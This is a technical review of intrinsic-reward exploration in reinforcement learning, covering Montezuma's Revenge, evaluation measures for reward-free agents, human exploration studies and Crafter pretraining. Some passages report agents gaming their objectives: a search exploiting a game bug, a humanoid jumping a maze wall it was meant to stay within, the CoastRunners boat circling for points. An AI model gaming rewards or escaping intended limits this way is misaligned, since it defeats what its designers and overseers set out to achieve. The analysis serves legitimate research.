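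The cause was sticky actions, a rule meant to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of button presses. The game ignored the agent's choice 25% of the time and repeated its previous action instead. Near a doorway, a repeated action can determine whether the agent stays in one room or crosses into the next, and the two rooms look completely different.

Suppose an unpredictable repeat takes the agent across with probability p, and let D² be the squared distance between the features of the two possible screens. The best possible forecast lies between them, and its average squared error is

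p(1 − p)D²

With p = ¼, the agent earns an average of 0.19 × D² per attempt, however long the model trains. This is the noisy-TV problem again, with the outcome at the doorway as the source of randomness instead of a coin flip. RND avoids it because both screens soon become familiar.

The curiosity agent finished with an average score of 400, compared with 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for an agent trained on the score alone. So the agent fell into the loop even though it was also learning from points, which the system weighted twice as heavily as the intrinsic reward. Without points, the agent would have no other reward to draw it out of the loop, so there is good reason to expect the same behavior in intrinsic-only training.

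Jarrett and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained Guo and colleagues' agent on Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no score, and its exploration stalled immediately. Adding the score helped only slightly. Without sticky actions, the same agent explored well. The paper doesn't report a two-room loop in these runs, but the contrast suggests the same cause.

Jarrett and colleagues' own method trains a network to summarise the unpredictable part of each outcome and gives that summary to the model. The model can then account for outcomes it could not have predicted, much as someone who loses a bet on a six can work out afterwards that the die must have shown another number. Reward comes mainly from what the model still gets wrong. With this change, the agent explored most of the rooms despite sticky actions, whether or not it received the score.

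### Dancing with skulls

The RND agent itself showed the other behaviour. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues noticed something similar in Pitfall!, another game.

They suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experiences them. On that account, the agent is rewarded for reaching rare screens, and danger is one of the things that make a screen rare, so the agent isn't seeking danger as such. The same could hold outside games, where near-accidents are also much less common than ordinary operation. But the explanation is tentative because it rests on watching the agent play, and the paper gives no count of how often the behaviour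 occurred or ended in death.

It is unclear whether an agent without the score would behave the same way, but the timing suggests that it might. The dancing began when the agent had no more points within easy reach, and novelty was probably the main influence on what it did next. An agent trained on novelty alone is in that position from the start, and if its return continues past death, it loses little by dying.

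But the score may also have made the dancing possible. The agent's return from points stopped at "game over", which gave it a reason to stay alive while it played with the skull. A score-free agent might be less careful and die more often. Its novelty reward from the skull might also fade sooner, because each jump over it trains the predictor on another such screen. The observation is a warning that novelty rewards can favour danger, but it cannot show how strong or lasting the attraction would be without the score.

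### Saving keys for the last two doors

The first level ends in a room behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but disappears when used. To finish, the agent has to leave two of the easier doors shut and carry two keys to the end.

Burda and colleagues found that their agent, which also received the score, rarely saved a key for later. Opening an easy door earned points immediately, and the novelty reward for saving the key was too small to outweigh those points. They conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch or avoid an object, but not plans that depend on decisions far apart in time.

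Without the score, opening a door would earn no points, but the agent would still have an incentive to use its keys early. An easy door can lead to a new room, which earns novelty reward immediately, while an unused key earns nothing further until the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value. With 0.999, it keeps about 61%, but the agent still has to reach the final room by luck before it can learn that the keys were worth saving.

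The fading of intrinsic reward might eventually help an agent trained without the score. Rooms behind the easy doors earn less intrinsic reward as they become familiar, while the game keeps giving points for opening those doors. The paper doesn't test this idea, and it reports no agent finishing the level without the score. When trained on both intrinsic reward and the score, the best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. One run visited all 24 rooms and finished the level once, with a best return of 17,500.

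### Where the game stands

Agents that use the score now do far better. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports an average of 196,312 points, and 263,111 in the best run. The earlier method it treats as the state of the art scored 43,791.

Mhammedi and Cohan's system begins with a search that takes largely random actions in many copies of the game, starting from saved positions. The search repeatedly restarts from the position with the highest score and uses RND's prediction error to break ties. They then train a policy on the game score, starting near the end of the best routes and working backwards. The search failed without RND's error, but no policy trains on that error. The score was also open to exploitation, and the researchers had to stop the search from using a newly discovered bug in the game.

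That system depends on returning to saved positions, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible elsewhere. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, trained an agent on one uninterrupted stream of play. The agent learns skills from an intrinsic reward and uses the score to decide when to apply them. It outperformed the other agents in their comparison on Montezuma's Revenge, but people still play the game at least as well.

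Score-free agents have come much closer to seeing the whole first level than to playing it for points. Guo and colleagues trained three kinds of agent with and without the score, using episodic returns throughout. These are the best average scores each reached during training:

| Intrinsic reward | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity with inverse-dynamics features | 3 | 300 |
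| RND | 2,306 | 4,554 |
| BYOL-Explore | 5,147 | 13,518 |

The BYOL-Explore agent slightly exceeded the human average of 4,753 points without learning from the game score. When it did learn from the score, it earned more than two and a half times as many points.

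## Checking agents after training: three Atari games and Minecraft

A game score is an awkward way to judge an agent that never learned from it, since a good explorer can score as low as an agent that gets stuck. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) tests three measures of exploration instead, calculated from recordings of several agents' behavior throughout training. Each measure is based on an idea that researchers also use as an intrinsic reward. A measure that closely tracked game scores or human play could help researchers judge agents in environments that have no score and no human players for comparison.

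### The recordings

The study covered seven agents. One pressed buttons at random, and another, the idle agent, did nothing. A third was trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on the game score alone. The other four used the intrinsic rewards from the previous two sections, the curiosity reward with inverse-dynamics features and the novelty reward RND. For each reward, Matusch and colleagues trained one agent on that reward alone and one on that reward plus the game score.

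Each agent played 100 million frames of each of three Atari games: Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge, and Seaquest, in which a submarine fends off sharks and rescues divers. All but the two curiosity agents also played 12 million frames of Treechop, a Minecraft task in which the player starts in a forest with an axe and earns a point for each block of wood. Matusch and colleagues left out those two agents and used fewer frames because Minecraft runs more slowly. The 26 agent-game pairs came to 2.1 billion steps in total.

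Testing a new intrinsic reward normally means training a new agent on it, which is slow. Researchers can use the recordings to try out a new formula in a single calculation, but the result only describes agents that were pursuing a different objective.

The measures depend on counting how often each screen appears, but full-size screens are too detailed to repeat often. Matusch and colleagues therefore shrank every screen to an 8-by-8-pixel greyscale image with four brightness levels. The ball in Breakout and the skull in Montezuma's Revenge are still visible at this size. For each agent and game, they counted how often each image x and action a led to each next image x′.

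### Four measures from one table of counts

Input entropy is high if the agent saw many different images and divided its time evenly among them. If p(x) is the share of steps the agent spent on image x, then

input entropy = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions affected what it saw next:

empowerment = H(a | x) − H(a | x, x′)

The first term is the uncertainty about which action the agent takes when it sees image x. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the next image is also known. If the next image reveals the action, the action must have affected that image.

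Information gain measures how much the recorded experience reveals about the rules of the game. For each pair of an image and an action, the calculation starts from a belief that treats every set of probabilities for the next image as equally plausible. Statisticians write this belief as Dir(1), a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are all 1. The calculation then adds 1 to the parameter of every next image that the agent saw at least once:

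information gain = Σ [H(Dir(1)) − H(Dir(1 + u))]

Here u is 1 for each next image that occurred and 0 for the rest, and the sum covers all pairs of an image and an action.

Human similarity compares the agent's images with those from recordings of people playing the same game:

human similarity = images that both saw ÷ images that either saw

Suppose an agent takes eight steps in a game with only two images, A and B, and two buttons:

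| Current image | Button | Times A came next | Times B came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 2 | 0 |
| A | Right | 0 | 2 |
| B | Left | 1 | 1 |
| B | Right | 1 | 1 |

The agent spent half its steps on each image, so its input entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, the most that two images allow.

The agent also pressed each button equally often, so H(a | x) is 0.69 too. The next image reveals which button the agent pressed on image A, but not on image B, where both buttons have the same effect. Only the steps on A contribute, so empowerment is ½ × 0.69 = 0.35.

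For information gain, each row for A contains one kind of outcome and adds 0.19, while each row for B contains two kinds and adds 0.13. The total is 0.64. Pressing left on A again and seeing A again would add nothing. If people playing this game saw only A, human similarity would be one image out of two, or 0.5.

The real games have thousands or millions of possible images, so the information-gain formula comes to about 0.42 for each distinct transition. In effect, it counts the distinct transitions the agent saw. This helps explain why information gain and input entropy had a correlation of 0.95 across the study.

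The empowerment formula measures the influence an agent actually used, not the influence it could have used. An agent that always takes the same action on a given image has zero empowerment, however much its actions affect the game, because the image leaves no uncertainty about what it will do. An expert that played this way would get the same value as the idle agent. In Breakout, the random agent had the highest empowerment.

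Keller and colleagues now sort intrinsic rewards into three similar families, which they call curiosity, entropy and competency. Empowerment belongs to the competency family.

### How well the measures tracked scores and people

A correlation of 1 means that two quantities lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. These are the correlations with the environment reward, which in these games is the score:

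| Game | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Minecraft | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| All four | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

The correlations with human similarity were higher: 0.89 for input entropy, 0.79 for information gain and 0.66 for empowerment. They also varied less between games. All lay between 0.56 and 0.96 except the correlation for empowerment in Seaquest, which was 0.44.

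Environment reward had a correlation of 0.67 with human similarity. Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards may be a better basis than game scores for building agents that behave like people. The overall correlations support this for input entropy and information gain. Their discussion extends the claim to all three measures, but empowerment, at 0.66, did no better than environment reward.

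The correlations with the score give more reason for caution. In Montezuma's Revenge, where intrinsic rewards have been most useful to researchers, none of the measures correlated strongly with the agent's score.

### The scores behind the correlations

The paper also gives the average reward per step over each agent's whole training run:

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge | Minecraft |
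|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Curiosity alone | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.0000 | – |
| Novelty alone | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.216 | 0.0013 |
| Score alone | 0.058 | 0.764 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Curiosity and score | 0.130 | 1.738 | 1.062 | – |
| Novelty and score | 0.074 | 1.099 | 4.237 | 0.0011 |

In Breakout, both agents trained on intrinsic reward alone earned more than the agent trained on the score alone. This fits the earlier finding that keeping the ball in play serves both curiosity and the score.

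In Seaquest, the agent with the highest input entropy was one of the worst players. It was trained on novelty alone and earned slightly less reward than an agent that pressed random buttons, and about a twelfth of what the best agent earned. Its input entropy was 17.0, equivalent to dividing its time evenly among 24 million different images. The best-scoring agent's entropy was 14.6, equivalent to 2.2 million images.

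In Montezuma's Revenge, Matusch and colleagues found that agents trained on novelty alone scored about a twentieth as much per step as agents trained on novelty and the game score together. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, the novelty-only agents scored about half as much, but that comparison used peak scores rather than averages over the whole of training. A score that rises and then falls would produce this kind of gap, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

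The Minecraft column contains almost no information, because every agent that did anything earned between 0.0011 and 0.0013 per step, the same as pressing buttons at random. In *MineRL*, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) created the Treechop task and reported that people collected 64 blocks of wood, the maximum. A random agent averaged 3.81 in its best stretch of 100 episodes, and two standard algorithms that learned from the reward for about 12 million frames did no better. It is therefore likely that no agent in the 2020 study learned to chop wood.

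### What one idle agent adds

The correlation of 0.98 is due to the idle agent, since the other four agents all earned the same reward. The idle agent had zero reward and very low entropy, so on a graph it is one point far from a tight cluster of four. A straight line fits such a pattern almost perfectly, however the four points are arranged within the cluster.

The published values make it possible to leave the idle agent out and recalculate. These are the correlations with input entropy:

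| Game | Reward, all agents | Reward, without the idle agent | Human similarity, all agents | Human similarity, without the idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | −0.13 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Minecraft | 0.98 | about −0.2 | 0.89 | unclear |

The Minecraft values have too few digits for a precise result. The paper's strongest result, the link between entropy and human similarity, holds in Breakout, weakens in Seaquest and disappears in Montezuma's Revenge. With only six agents per game, the recalculated figures are uncertain too. But they suggest that much of the original result came from the difference between doing something and doing nothing, which researchers can usually see without help.

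Matusch and colleagues treat the correlations for single games as exploratory, because each is based on at most seven agents. The overall correlations are statistically significant, but the 26 pairings behind them are not independent, because they come from four games and a handful of algorithms. The agents trained on novelty or curiosity were also already pursuing something close to input entropy.

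### How much depends on the formula

The random agent had the highest input entropy and information gain in Minecraft. Matusch and colleagues think this is because turning the camera at random produces many different images without the agent getting anywhere. The camera works much like the noisy TV, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) derives that agents rewarded for surprise are attracted to a random display in the same way.

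Information gain depends heavily on how the formula counts repeated transitions. A more standard version adds the number of times each transition occurred instead of 1. With that version, information gain's correlation with reward fell from 0.49 to −0.44, and its correlation with human similarity fell from 0.79 to −0.36.

The formula may explain why. When there are many possible images, 100 repeats of the same transition add about 97 to the total, while 100 different transitions add about 42. An agent that goes round in circles therefore gets a higher total than one that explores.

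Matusch and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that these games are nearly predictable, so seeing a transition once is enough. In the recordings, more than 80% of image-action pairs led to only one next image, but some of those pairs may have occurred only once and so could not have led to more. The researchers also say they found their version more effective in practice, which means they did not fix the formula in advance. In fairness, two other versions, based on the logarithm and the square root of the counts, gave slightly higher correlations.

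Human similarity scores are also hard to interpret. The agents' images overlapped with people's by at most 3.5% in Breakout, 1.2% in Montezuma's Revenge, 0.4% in Seaquest and 0.004% in Minecraft. The recordings of people playing Atari contain only about 250,000 frames per game, so an agent that saw 24 million different images could not overlap with them by more than about 1%, even if it had seen everything the people saw.

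The researchers tried a second measure of similarity, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares how often the agent and the people saw each image, while the original measure depends only on whether they saw it. With the second measure, the correlation between reward and human similarity dropped from 0.67 to 0.26. The correlations for input entropy and information gain also dropped, to 0.77 and 0.67, while the correlation for empowerment stayed at 0.66.

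This change strengthens the paper's conclusion, because all three measures now do much better than the score. It also means the link between scores and human play can look fairly strong or quite weak, depending on a technical choice with no obvious right answer.

### The people in the recordings

Matusch and colleagues say they did not know what instructions the human players had received. The instructions matter because people trying to win a game behave differently from people looking around. The papers describing the two data sets give some information about the instructions.

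The Atari recordings come from *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019). The four players were amateurs who already knew the games. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, which gave players time to plan each move. In Montezuma's Revenge they averaged 38,715 points in 15 minutes, about eight times the usual human average. In eight of the 20 games, players matched, beat or came close to community world records.

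The Minecraft players also had an incentive to pursue the reward. Guss and colleagues ran a public game server where players chose a task and received in-game currency in proportion to the reward they earned. The server also offered an open-ended survival mode without this incentive, but the 2020 study used recordings from Treechop, one of the tasks that earned currency.

"Human similarity" therefore means similarity to people who were playing for points and, in Atari, playing extremely well. It is weak evidence of how people explore when they have no assigned goal. The low correlation between score and human similarity is also harder to interpret, because agents that earned more points should, if anything, have resembled these players more. A likely explanation is that most of the agents played too badly to reach the parts of the game where skilled players spend their time.

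### Other ways to check

The paper lists several other ways to evaluate agents trained without the environment's reward. Each requires something that may not be available:

| Check | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Game score | An environment that has a score | May fail where many different tasks are possible |
| Rooms visited or map covered | Knowledge of how the environment is laid out | Does not carry over to unknown environments |
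| Later tasks | Someone to design suitable tasks | The result depends on which tasks they choose |
| Videos of behaviour | People to watch them | Gives no numbers to compare |
| General measures such as information gain | Recordings of the agent | Unclear what kind of behaviour they pick up |

A room count is easy to interpret, but researchers need information that the agent never sees. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, researchers counted rooms in Montezuma's Revenge by reading the current room's number from the game's memory, but no such number is available for a robot in an unfamiliar building.

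Testing an agent on later tasks is more practical if the purpose of exploration is to prepare it for something else. *URLB* (2021) set out a standard procedure for this. An agent trains without any task reward for up to two million steps, and the researchers save copies at four points. Each copy then gets 100,000 steps to learn a particular task from that task's reward. A good result shows that the earlier training was useful preparation, but not what the agent would do if left to follow its intrinsic reward.

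Videos are often the best way to find out what an agent is doing, which is the more important question for safety. By watching them, researchers discovered that agents were dancing over skulls in Montezuma's Revenge and tagging walls in a maze. A room count would not have revealed either behaviour, and both might have scored as successful exploration on input entropy. However, videos are slow to review, and viewers can miss problems they aren't looking for.

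### People who saw no score

A fairer comparison with human explorers needs people who don't know what the game rewards. Du, Kosoy and colleagues set up such an experiment in *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (2023), and Lidayan, Du and colleagues reported it fully in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025).

The researchers used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which the player gathers food and materials, fights enemies and makes tools. The players were 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or over. A short video explained the buttons but mentioned no goal, and the screen showed no score. Players then had up to 20 minutes to do as they liked. The researchers tracked achievements, such as making a tool for the first time, without displaying them to the players.

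For comparison, the researchers trained two kinds of agent on intrinsic reward alone. One received a novelty reward built on RND, and the other a reward for visiting as wide a range of situations as possible. A third kind learned from a hand-written reward for achievements and staying alive. They trained 13 agents of each kind, each for a million steps.

Adults did better than both kinds of intrinsically trained agent on all five measures of exploration, which included achievements and the share of the map visited. The agents trained on achievements matched the adults on one measure, the average number of achievements per game. Agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to perform about as well.

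Part of that gap comes from what people already knew. More than half of the adults and about three-quarters of the children had played Minecraft, so they had good reason to expect that trees supply wood and wood makes tools, which the agents had to discover from scratch.

The measures also ranked differently than in the 2020 study. People who made more achievements had higher entropy and empowerment, but information gain was not significantly linked to achievements. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can score high on information gain by trying every button everywhere, even though most buttons do nothing in most places.

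They also calculated empowerment differently. Their formula adds up the largest influence that any choice of actions could have in each situation the player has experienced, so being decisive doesn't lower a player's score. However, the description of each situation includes the player's inventory, and many achievements consist of adding something to it. Players could also stop early, and those who kept going had more time to raise both their empowerment and their number of achievements. Some of the correlation therefore probably comes from the set-up.

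The agents trained to seek a wide range of situations ended up with lower entropy than the other trained agents. Their reward used distances between situations in a learned representation, while the researchers measured entropy by counting situations they had defined themselves. An agent trained to increase entropy by one measure can evidently score poorly on another.

Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues conclude that variety may be a useful guide early in exploration, and control a better one later.

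The researchers also recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough for this analysis, those who mentioned goals more often, such as wanting to collect stones, tended to earn more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people may explore by setting and pursuing their own goals, which none of the three measures captures directly.

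Another comparison used Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to create new ones. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) measured an element's empowerment by how many new elements it could lead to. For example, "human" leads to 83 and "alien" to one. People balanced empowerment against uncertainty about what a combination would produce, while most of the language models relied mainly on uncertainty.

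Language models have improved greatly since then. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. When the games came out in March, the leading AI models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of the levels than the median for members of the public who completed the level. About 500 people took part.

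GPT-6 Astra's result shows that an AI system can now explore an unfamiliar game at least as efficiently as people do. It doesn't strengthen the case for the rewards in the 2020 study, because GPT-6 Astra isn't an intrinsic-only agent. The test counts how much experience a player needs to reach a hidden goal, so it avoids the difficulty of measuring similarity but only works in games where someone has put a goal.

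### From measure to reward

Matusch and colleagues expected input entropy and information gain to have similar effects as rewards, because the two were closely correlated in the recordings. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) tested a version of this by rewarding some agents for novelty and others for information gain. The agents rewarded for information gain explored more thoroughly, both when they stored their knowledge in tables and when they used a neural-network world model. Two measures can be correlated in existing agents and still produce different behaviour in agents trained to maximise them.

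Training on empowerment has taken longer to get working in large environments. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) got it working by first teaching an agent a varied set of skills. They estimated a situation's empowerment from the number of distinguishable skills the agent could carry out from there, then rewarded a second policy for reaching situations with many options. In a fast version of Crafter, agents trained this way made and used tools and, early in training, built shelters at night when enemies appeared.

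The reward did not specify that these agents should build anything, but the designers chose to count only the agent's influence over its inventory. If they had included health, hunger and thirst, an agent could have increased its empowerment by learning to control them precisely, including how to lower its own health.

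## Intrinsic pretraining in a Minecraft-style world

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a game for testing agents with and without a reward. Lidayan and colleagues later gave the same game to adults and children. Its world is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves, and the player sees only the nine-by-seven area around them. Food, water and rest run down constantly, and the player starts to lose health if any of them reaches zero. Zombies and skeletons also take health, and the player dies when none is left.

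The game has 22 achievements, many of which depend on others. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which the player makes from wood, coal and iron near a table and a furnace. Building the furnace requires stone, which the player can mine only after making a wooden pickaxe at a table. The environment gives a reward of 1 the first time the player unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also adds 0.1 for each point of health gained and subtracts 0.1 for each point lost.

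Crafter runs slowly, so *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) reimplements it as Craftax-Classic, which is up to 250 times faster. On one graphics processor, a standard algorithm that learns from the environment reward can play a billion steps of Craftax-Classic in under an hour, and it earns 90% of the maximum reward. The paper also introduces the full Craftax, a much harder game with nine floors and 65 achievements.

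### No direction to run in

Super Mario Bros. scrolls one way, so an agent that keeps finding new screens is also getting through the level. Crafter has no set route and generates a new map for every episode, so an agent can find unfamiliar landscape indefinitely without making anything, while making a new pickaxe changes only one small icon in the inventory.

The new maps also change a curious agent's incentive to stay alive. In Breakout and Mario, death returned the agent to an opening it could already predict, which gave it a reason to avoid dying. In Crafter, death leads to a world the agent has never seen.

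An agent can't survive by standing still here either, because it faces hunger, thirst and zombies. Hafner points out that in earlier games a player often could, which left intrinsic objectives open to degenerate solutions.

### The first agents without a reward

Hafner trained two agents on intrinsic reward alone, each for a million steps. One used the novelty reward RND, and the other used Plan2Explore, from *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020). Plan2Explore trains several networks, five in the original experiments, to predict what follows each action, and rewards the agent for going where their predictions disagree. If the agent flips a coin enough times, all the networks learn to predict a ½ chance of heads, and the reward disappears even though the coin is still random.

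These are Hafner's results, with agents that learned from the environment reward and expert human players for comparison:

| Player | Score (%) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5 | 14.3 |
| DreamerV2, trained on the reward | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| PPO, trained on the reward | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Plan2Explore, no reward | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| RND, no reward | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Random actions | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The return is the total reward in an episode late in training. The score covers the whole of training and favours breadth. If sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i, then

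score = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

Raising an achievement's success rate from 0% to 1% adds 0.69 to the sum, while raising one from 90% to 95% adds only 0.05. Hafner chose this formula partly because agents without a reward may try something a few times and then move on.

RND beats random actions on score but does much worse on return. The RND agent drank water in 52% of episodes, against 9% for random actions, and very occasionally collected coal and placed a furnace. But waking up after sleep also counts as an achievement, and the random agent did so in 94% of episodes, against 8% for the RND agent.

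Sleeping may offer too little novelty. The RND agent may also have died too soon, because Hafner used a continuing return, under which the agent lost only the current map when it died. A million steps was also a short training run, and later work on the same game has used many more.

### Learning inside a world model

Keller and colleagues tested each of their 24 intrinsic rewards in Craftax-Classic, using the same kind of agent throughout and images as input. Everything the agent learns passes through its world model, which has three jobs:

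1. It compresses the current image and combines it with a memory of earlier steps. The resulting list of numbers is the model's state.
2. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state and whether the game will continue.
3. It rebuilds the image from the state, so that training forces the state to keep what is on the screen. Two variants of the agent replace this job with a different training signal.

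The agent can then practise without playing the game. Starting from a recorded situation, it chooses an action and the model predicts the result, and this repeats for 15 steps. Researchers call this training in imagination. Each imagined step earns an intrinsic reward, and the exploration policy learns from these rewards. The policy then plays the real game, and the new experience improves the model.

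Two more networks, the task heads, are trained on the game's own reward. One learns to predict the reward from the model's state, using rewards recorded during real play. The other is a task policy, trained in imagined play to maximise the predicted reward. Their training signal doesn't reach the rest of the agent, so removing both heads would leave the exploration unchanged. The task reward can therefore measure how useful the exploration was without affecting it.

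The agent still receives some information about the task. The world model learns from real deaths to predict when a game ends, and the exploration return stops at a predicted death. With the discount factor Keller and colleagues used, an agent earning a steady reward of 1 per step loses about 333 in discounted return by dying. Burda and colleagues removed this end-of-game signal from their Atari experiments. In Crafter, the signal is informative because survival is a large part of the task.

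### Half the return without practice

After five million steps of exploration, the best combination of intrinsic reward and world model achieved 51% of the return of an agent trained on the task, before its task policy had taken any steps in the real game. This is a strong result compared with the scores from 2021, but the researchers chose it from 72 combinations based on its task return.

Simple body control was much easier than Craftax. Keller and colleagues ran 25 tasks in which a simulated body has to stand, walk, balance or reach for something, using readings from its joints. After a million steps, agents trained on many of the intrinsic rewards matched the agent trained on the task reward. Learning from images doesn't seem to explain the worse results in Craftax, because a simulated walker also did well when it learned from images. Keller and colleagues attribute them to Craftax's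 long chains of achievements, which require more memory and planning.

The task policy is also limited to practising what the exploration policy happened to reach. If exploration never produced an iron pickaxe, no recorded step contains the reward for making one, so the reward predictor has no example to learn from.

Curiosity rewards did best overall. One of the simplest, prediction error on the world model's own state, did very well in Craftax. Many of the rewards for variety or control did not help there, although they had beaten random exploration in body-control tasks. Keller and colleagues suspect that, when working from images, the control rewards, which include empowerment, cannot reliably estimate how strongly actions affect outcomes.

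*From Curiosity to Competence* suggests another reason. An agent needs a good model of its world before it can calculate empowerment, so a reward for control may guide it poorly at the start, when its model is worst. Keller and colleagues also simplified several control methods to fit them into one system. Their results are better evidence about these simplified versions than about control as a goal, especially since Ji and colleagues got empowerment to produce tool-making in a fast version of Crafter.

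### Half a million steps of practice

Keller and colleagues then trained the agents on the task for 500,000 steps of real play. They kept each world model and its recorded experience, replaced the task heads with untrained ones, and let the task reward update the world model. The best pretrained agent reached a return of 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to match that return.

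That comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration. With those included, pretraining took 5.5 million steps to do what ordinary training did in 3.1 million on one task. For two tasks like this one, the totals would be 6 million and 6.2 million, so pretraining would save only 200,000 steps. Pretraining makes sense when one agent will face many tasks, or when steps without a task are easy to collect.

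The best agent used a reward called Never Give Up, which multiplies two measures of novelty. The first is RND's prediction error, which fades over the course of training. The second is high when a situation differs from those stored in a memory of the current run, so it recovers at the start of each new run. Keller and colleagues think this memory helps with achievements that depend on one another. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because in their version the memory covers only the 15 steps of an imagined run while the policy is learning, and a chain of crafting steps usually takes much longer.

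In Craftax, more practice in imagination led to worse performance after real practice. The researchers gave the task heads 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates in imagination before any real practice. The simulated walker improved with every increase, both immediately and after real practice. The Craftax agent did better immediately with 50,000 updates than with 5,000, but worse after real practice. Increasing the updates to 500,000 brought no further immediate gain and a large loss after real practice.

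Keller and colleagues explain that the model may be accurate in familiar situations but poor in those the agent needs for further progress. Extra practice then commits the policy to what the model already covers. The problem resembles reward hacking because the policy optimises a predicted reward in a predicted world, and both predictions are proxies. But the paper doesn't show the agents exploiting specific errors in the model, so over-commitment is the safer description.

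Separating exploration from the task may be part of what helps. In the full Craftax, Matthews and colleagues added three intrinsic bonuses to the environment reward. None improved the total and one clearly lowered it, perhaps by distracting the agent from a reward that was already frequent enough to learn from. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) later reported a method with no intrinsic bonus that was competitive there with methods that used one. An agent that explores first doesn't have to give up task reward to seek novelty, but nobody has compared this approach with adding bonuses to the task reward under the same conditions.

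### Rewarding open futures

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) rewards agents for reaching situations whose futures are hard to predict. One network summarises a situation and an action, and another summarises a later situation. Training pulls the summaries together if they come from the same run and pushes them apart otherwise. The reward is the distance between the two summaries.

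If the networks learned perfectly, the average reward for taking action a in situation s would be

−Σ p(f | s, a) ln[p(f | s, a) / p(f)]

Here p(f | s, a) is the chance of later being in situation f, and p(f) is how common f is in the agent's past experience. Suppose the agent has spent equal time in four places. An action that always leads to the same place earns −ln 4, or −1.39. An action equally likely to lead to any of the four earns 0, the maximum. The agent therefore prefers positions from which it might end up anywhere it has been before.

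In Craftax-Classic without any task reward, this agent unlocked more achievements than agents trained on RND, on curiosity with inverse-dynamics features or on a reward for variety within each episode. It also visited every cell in a large grid with a noisy TV. The networks could ignore the noise because it had no effect on what happened next. Randomness that changes the agent's future, such as the sticky actions at the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge, would be a harder test.

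Keller and colleagues tested their own version of this reward, which gained an average of only 0.8% across nine tests of later adaptation, compared with 17.7% for plain prediction error. The set-ups differed greatly. Mohamed and colleagues trained for a billion steps, 200 times as many as Keller and colleagues, and gave the agent a ready-made description of its surroundings and inventory instead of an image. They also chose settings separately for each environment, and in Craftax their "future" was usually only a step or two ahead, while Keller and colleagues looked much further. An intrinsic reward that needs this much adjustment depends heavily on its designers' judgement about which behaviour counts as success.

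With the same reward, a simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze learned to get out by jumping over the wall, which none of the other exploration methods in the comparison discovered. Mohamed and colleagues present this as a sign of good exploration, and it is by their measure, the number of positions visited. But a designer who had relied on the wall to keep the robot in would consider it a failure.

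### Specifying the task afterwards

Sekar and colleagues argued in 2020 that, because collecting experience takes a lot of resources, an agent should explore once, without a reward, and receive a reward function for each task later. Their system applies that function to the recorded experience and trains a policy in imagination. On 20 body-control tasks, it nearly matched an agent that had the reward all along. Keller and colleagues go further and propose that preparing a world model for later tasks is the main purpose of intrinsic motivation.

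On this view, a novelty reward no longer has to stand in for the task. The explorer doesn't need to play Crafter well, and fading curiosity matters less if the model keeps what the agent learned. But someone still has to write the task reward, and it can still be wrong. If the CoastRunners boat had explored out of curiosity before training on the game's points, it would have had the same incentive to circle in the lagoon, and the exploration might have made the lagoon easier to find.

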